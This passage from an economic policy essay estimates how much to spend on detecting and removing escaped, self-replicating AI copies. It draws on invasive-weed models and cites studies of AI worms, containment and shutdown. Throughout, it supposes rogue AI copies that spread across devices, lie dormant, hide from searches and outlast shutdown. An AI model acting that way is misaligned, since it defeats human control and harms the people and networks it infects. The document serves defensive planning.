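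These savings depend on how much computing the copies could find. If there were enough for only 1,000 copies, perhaps because lawful users outbid them for the rest, responding on day 30 instead of day 120 would save $8.9 million. If there were enough for 10 million, it would save $3.9 billion. The technical requirements give only a rough idea of the limit. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that the Anthropic researchers ran a 25-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. At that rate, 100,000 copies would need 1.5 million boxes, all vulnerable and well enough connected to work together.

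### The break-even budget

A standing team costs money every year, but it saves money only in years when copies escape. The most a manager should pay for it is

break-even yearly budget = p × [C(120) − C(30)]

where p is the yearly chance of an escape that would keep growing. The formula assumes that the team always responds by day 30 and that, without it, nobody would respond until day 120. It is the same limit that applied to weed searches, with a chance of escape in place of the rate of arrival.

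| Copies double every | Damage per copy per day | Saving per escape | Budget at 1% chance | Budget at 10% chance | Budget at 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | $100 | $463 million | $4.6 million | $46 million | $232 million |
| Week | $10,000 | $27.8 billion | $278 million | $2.8 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Month | $100 | $885,000 | $8,900 | $89,000 | $443,000 |
| Month | $10,000 | $61 million | $608,000 | $6.1 million | $30 million |
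| Half-year | $100 | $130,000 | $1,300 | $13,000 | $65,000 |
| Half-year | $10,000 | $12 million | $121,000 | $1.2 million | $6.0 million |

The largest budget in the table is about ten million times the smallest. With monthly doubling, $100 of damage and an escape chance of 10% or less, the budget would cover at most one full-time salary, and the manager could rely on people who already handle security incidents. The growth rate matters most when it is high enough for the copies to reach thousands of machines before anyone responds.

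Past malware gives a rough check on the damage figures. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2017 worm NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. To do that much harm by day 120, the copies that double weekly would each have to cause about $3,600 of damage per day, which is between the two values in the table. But NotPetya was one very harmful worm, so we can infer little about the average from it.

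The chance of escape is even harder to estimate. Managers of invasive plants can start from the share of earlier arrivals that became harmful, but by October 2026 nobody had reported a self-sustaining population of AI copies. Three years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly chances above 63%. Past years are also a poor guide to future ones because the models are improving.

Experts disagree about how to fill this gap. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who says the scenario is reasonable to study but its likelihood is unknown. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account. Anthropic sells AI models, so commercial interests could affect its forecasts, though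 others can check the experiments.

### Spending less than the limit

The break-even budget is only an upper limit. For the example weed, the best search budget was about a twentieth of it. In Gordon and Loeb's well-known 2002 model of information security spending, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss it protects against, and is often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to controls on AI agents. With weekly doubling, $100 of damage and a 10% chance of escape, the expected loss without a team is $47 million a year, so the best budget under this rule would be at most $17 million.

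This rule assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. But a response team may need a minimum size to work at all. If $30 million a year bought a response on day 60 and any smaller sum bought nothing, the manager should spend the $30 million, because it would save about $45 million a year on average. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling is useful for deciding whether to enlarge a working team, but it could wrongly rule out creating one.

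Money can also go towards preventing escapes. Suppose better-isolated test computers would cut the chance of escape from 10% to 5%. This would be worth $23 million a year if nobody responded to an escape until day 120, but only about $280,000 if a team responded by day 30, because each escape would cost much less. Adding the separately estimated values of the computers and the response team would therefore count much of the same saving twice.

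The comparison also depends on what causes escapes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, described the Hugging Face intrusion as negligence, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. If careless testing is the main cause, a few companies could cheaply remove much of the risk, but if criminals release copies deliberately, better test computers would make little difference.

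A response can help even if escapes remain just as frequent. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a defender who can pay to find weaknesses, to repair them faster, or to do enough of both to make attacks unprofitable. The best choice depends on the cost of each, and sometimes it is to tolerate attacks and invest only in faster repair. In the break-even formula, this lowers the cost of an escape while p stays the same. Deterrence works only on attackers who weigh the cost of an attack, so it is more relevant to criminals than to an agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task.

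### When a remote disaster decides the answer

The table of budgets treats damage as a steady loss per copy. An escape might instead have a very small chance of causing an extreme loss, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a response on day 120 would leave some chance of a $1 trillion disaster, while a response on day 30 would prevent it. The table uses weekly doubling, $100 of ordinary damage, a 10% yearly chance of escape and a team that costs $10 million a year.

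| Chance of the disaster in a late response | Expected saving per escape | Break-even yearly budget | Benefit-cost ratio of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $463 million | $46 million | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | $563 million | $56 million | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | $1.5 billion | $146 million | 15 |
| 1% | $10.5 billion | $1.05 billion | 105 |

The team and its work are the same in every row, so a ratio of 105 mainly reflects the assumed 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage and is almost no guide to how well the team performs. No record or experiment can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance here. With monthly doubling, even a 0.01% chance adds $100 million to an ordinary saving of $885,000, though it is doubtful that 160 copies could do that much damage.

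The same problem affects the New Zealand insect trap model, in which a class of insect expected about once in 300 years accounted for half of the timber loss. Foresters can at least study destructive insects in other countries. If analysts of rogue AI report ordinary and extreme losses separately, readers can see which part of a ratio has some evidence behind it.

Economists have estimated what avoiding the worst outcomes from AI is worth, but for a different purpose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares an imagined future in which advanced AI brings rapid growth with some risk of catastrophe to one in which society gives up part of its consumption every year in return for certain prosperity. A planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year for that certainty, even at the low estimates of risk associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes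 that spending on AI safety is far too low.

That figure is the value of removing the whole risk. Like the $324,000 for the Michigan power plant, it does not show that any available programme would achieve the reduction. A planner who would pay 10% of consumption to remove the risk should pay nothing for a programme that doesn't work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a working paper by Jones cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also concerns the whole risk rather than the removal of escaped copies.

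*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to the mathematics of invasions. It uses a predator-prey equation from ecology, where the prey is the economy's surplus and the predator is the harm from AI agents that pursue a measured target rather than what people wanted. The model does not treat this harm as a number of copies that a manager could count and remove at some cost per copy, so its results do not give a budget for a response team.

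### Eradicating, containing or accepting the copies

With no response, the copies would eventually fill the available computing and do $3.65 billion of damage a year. A manager might try to contain them by restricting access to computing. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities more strictly, and internet providers could disconnect infected devices. Suppose these measures cost $200 million a year, including the inconvenience to lawful users, and cut the number of copies that could run from 100,000 to 10,000.

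| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eradicate on day 30 | $5.4 million, once |
| Eradicate on day 120 | $192 million, once |
| Contain at 10,000 copies | $565 million a year |
| Accept 100,000 copies | $3.65 billion a year |

Eradication is by far the cheapest option if it works. Clearing a copy costs as much as the damage it does in 20 days, whereas clearing a hectare of the weed never prevented enough damage to cover its cost. Accepting the copies would be cheaper than clearing all 100,000 only if each did less than about 28 cents of damage a day.

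Repeat escapes could change this order. A year of containment costs $565 million. The same money could cover eradicating about 100 new populations, plus the damage they did first, if a team found each by day 30, but only one if it found them on day 120. So repeated eradication may be affordable only with early detection.

The removal cost is also a guess, and the largest costs might fall on bystanders. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades responses by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, more severe ones include shutting down networks, and the most severe include shutting down power supplies, which could endanger people on life support. If eradicating the copies on day 120 required network shutdowns that cost the public $20 billion, containing them forever would be cheaper, at a present value of $11.3 billion.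 Discounting matters again here because containment has no end date.

Removal also takes time. According to the Anthropic researchers' account in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, when internet providers quarantined homes infected with Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices, 92% of the infections were gone in 14 days, or about 18% a day. When customers were not notified, 74% were gone, or about 9.6% a day. A population that doubles weekly grows 9.9% a day, so the quarantine would shrink it, while removal without notification would not quite stop its growth. Even under the quarantine, reducing 93,500 copies to one would take about 140 days, compared with 65 days for the 195 copies present on day 30.

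A containment programme that is slightly too weak can therefore cost money every year and leave most of the population in place. *AgentWorm* (2026) shows this in a model of attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, where an agent can catch the infection again after somebody cleans it. The share of agents that stay infected in the long run is

1 − γ/β, with β = ln(1 + k × a) and γ = −ln(1 − c)

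where k is the number of agents that each infected agent attacks per cycle, a is the share of attacks that succeed, and c is the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. For the most resistant AI model in the study, a was 0.40. With k = 5, infections triple each cycle at first, and if operators clean 5% of the infected agents each time, about 95% of all agents stay infected. By the same formula, cleaning half of them would still leave about 37% infected. The infection dies out only if operators clean more than two-thirds per cycle. The number of attacks per cycle is an assumption of the study, so the size of the clean-up that a real network needs would differ.

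### False alarms

A detection programme will also react to harmless activity. Suppose each false alarm costs $500,000, because a company stops its tests or a cloud provider suspends lawful customers. With weekly doubling, ordinary damage and a 10% chance of escape, the break-even budget of $46 million a year would cover about 93 false alarms, with nothing left to pay the team. With monthly doubling, the break-even budget is much smaller and would cover about one false alarm every six years.

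False alarms also make real ones easier to miss. With 20 false alarms a year and one escape every ten years, staff would investigate 200 of them for each real one. After the first hundred, they would have good reason to expect the next to be false. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let one real alert pass.

A cheap first step reduces both problems. If staff could pause the suspicious activity for $10,000 while they investigated, and 19 of the 20 false alarms ended there, the yearly cost would fall from $10 million to $700,000. The team could then afford to react to weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher makes a similar case for automatic "circuit-breakers" that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. The circuit-breakers are meant for accidents among interacting systems. Gruetzemacher prefers that officials authorize and then escalate deliberate steps against an AI that works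 to undermine human control.

Automatic action can contain attacks faster than human review, but it can also contain fewer of them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attacks over two days. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 of the attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When an AI model could isolate suspects and dismiss alerts without human review, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer who was responding to an incident.

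For a population that doubles weekly, saving 20 minutes makes almost no difference, because the number of copies grows by only about 0.14% in that time. The 15 extra attacks that people contained matter much more. Automation would be more useful against an intruder that can steal data within minutes, and at night or during a large incident, when people cannot keep up with the alerts.

A manager also needs to decide how much evidence should trigger a costly response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use. By level 4, incidents are widespread and measurable harm has occurred, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. Waiting for level 4 would be like demanding proof that a weed is harmful before acting against it, except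 that the wait could cost hundreds of millions of dollars within months.

### Where copies differ from weeds

Several features of AI copies make the weed calculation too optimistic. A copy needs no mate, so no Allee effect would slow the growth of a small population. One surviving copy that doubled weekly would grow to 50,000 in about 116 days. At the assumed costs, clearing 99.9% of the 93,500 copies present on day 120 would take about $192 million, but the remaining 94 or so would grow back above 50,000 in ten weeks.

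Surviving copies might also lie dormant. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system could leave inactive clones on many devices and restart them when people relax the restrictions. Buried weed seeds pose a similar problem, but managers can often estimate how long a species' seeds live and keep searching until then. Nobody can make that estimate for a stored file. The example's $2,000 per copy leaves out the cost of this continued monitoring.

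A rogue AI could also be reintroduced from stored weights after every running copy is gone. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its weights again from a public site. If only a small group held the weights, officials might be able to stop them from spreading, but *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues advise governments to improve the security of model weights.

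In Fletcher and colleagues' formula for weeds, the infestation size above which containment is cheaper than eradication falls towards zero as seeds live longer. Model weights that people can always download again are like seeds that never die, so eradicating a publicly available model would have no end date. In practice, it would mean watching permanently for new populations and quickly removing each one, which would differ little from containment.

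The models in earlier sections also assume that searching doesn't change how easy the invader is to find. That is reasonable for plants, but AI agents could hide from a search by copying themselves less often or producing less network traffic, which would slow their growth. TechRadar reports that the Anthropic researchers think this trade-off favours defenders, because a fast-spreading worm would send files of several gigabytes to newly infected devices. If hiding increased the doubling time from one week to two, there would be 3,700 copies on day 120 instead of 93,500. Hiding would lead to a larger population only if it more than doubled the time before anyone responded.

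In other ways, a rogue AI is easier to remove than a weed. A company can shut down copies that run on its own computers, and a provider can cancel stolen access codes. The L.A. Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports that a proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to have a single access point for shutting down their systems. This would help against models too large to run elsewhere, but it would do little against a small model on household devices or the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which doesn't need any company's service.

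Much of the case for early action would also hold with a central switch. With copies doubling every week, responding on day 30 instead of day 120 would save $276 million even if the switch cut the cost of removing each copy from $2,000 to nothing, because the copies would do that much less damage.

Defenders' tools may improve too, so waiting could lower the cost of removing each copy. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find weaknesses so that owners can fix them. But if the cost per copy halved every year, a 90-day wait would lower it by only 16%, while the number of copies could grow 7,400-fold. Leaving damage aside, waiting reduces the total cost of removal only if the cost per copy halves faster than the copies double. Better AI would also help the attackers. In the trials, the worm broke into machines by using advisories published to warn defenders about three weaknesses,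 all of which became public after its model's training ended.
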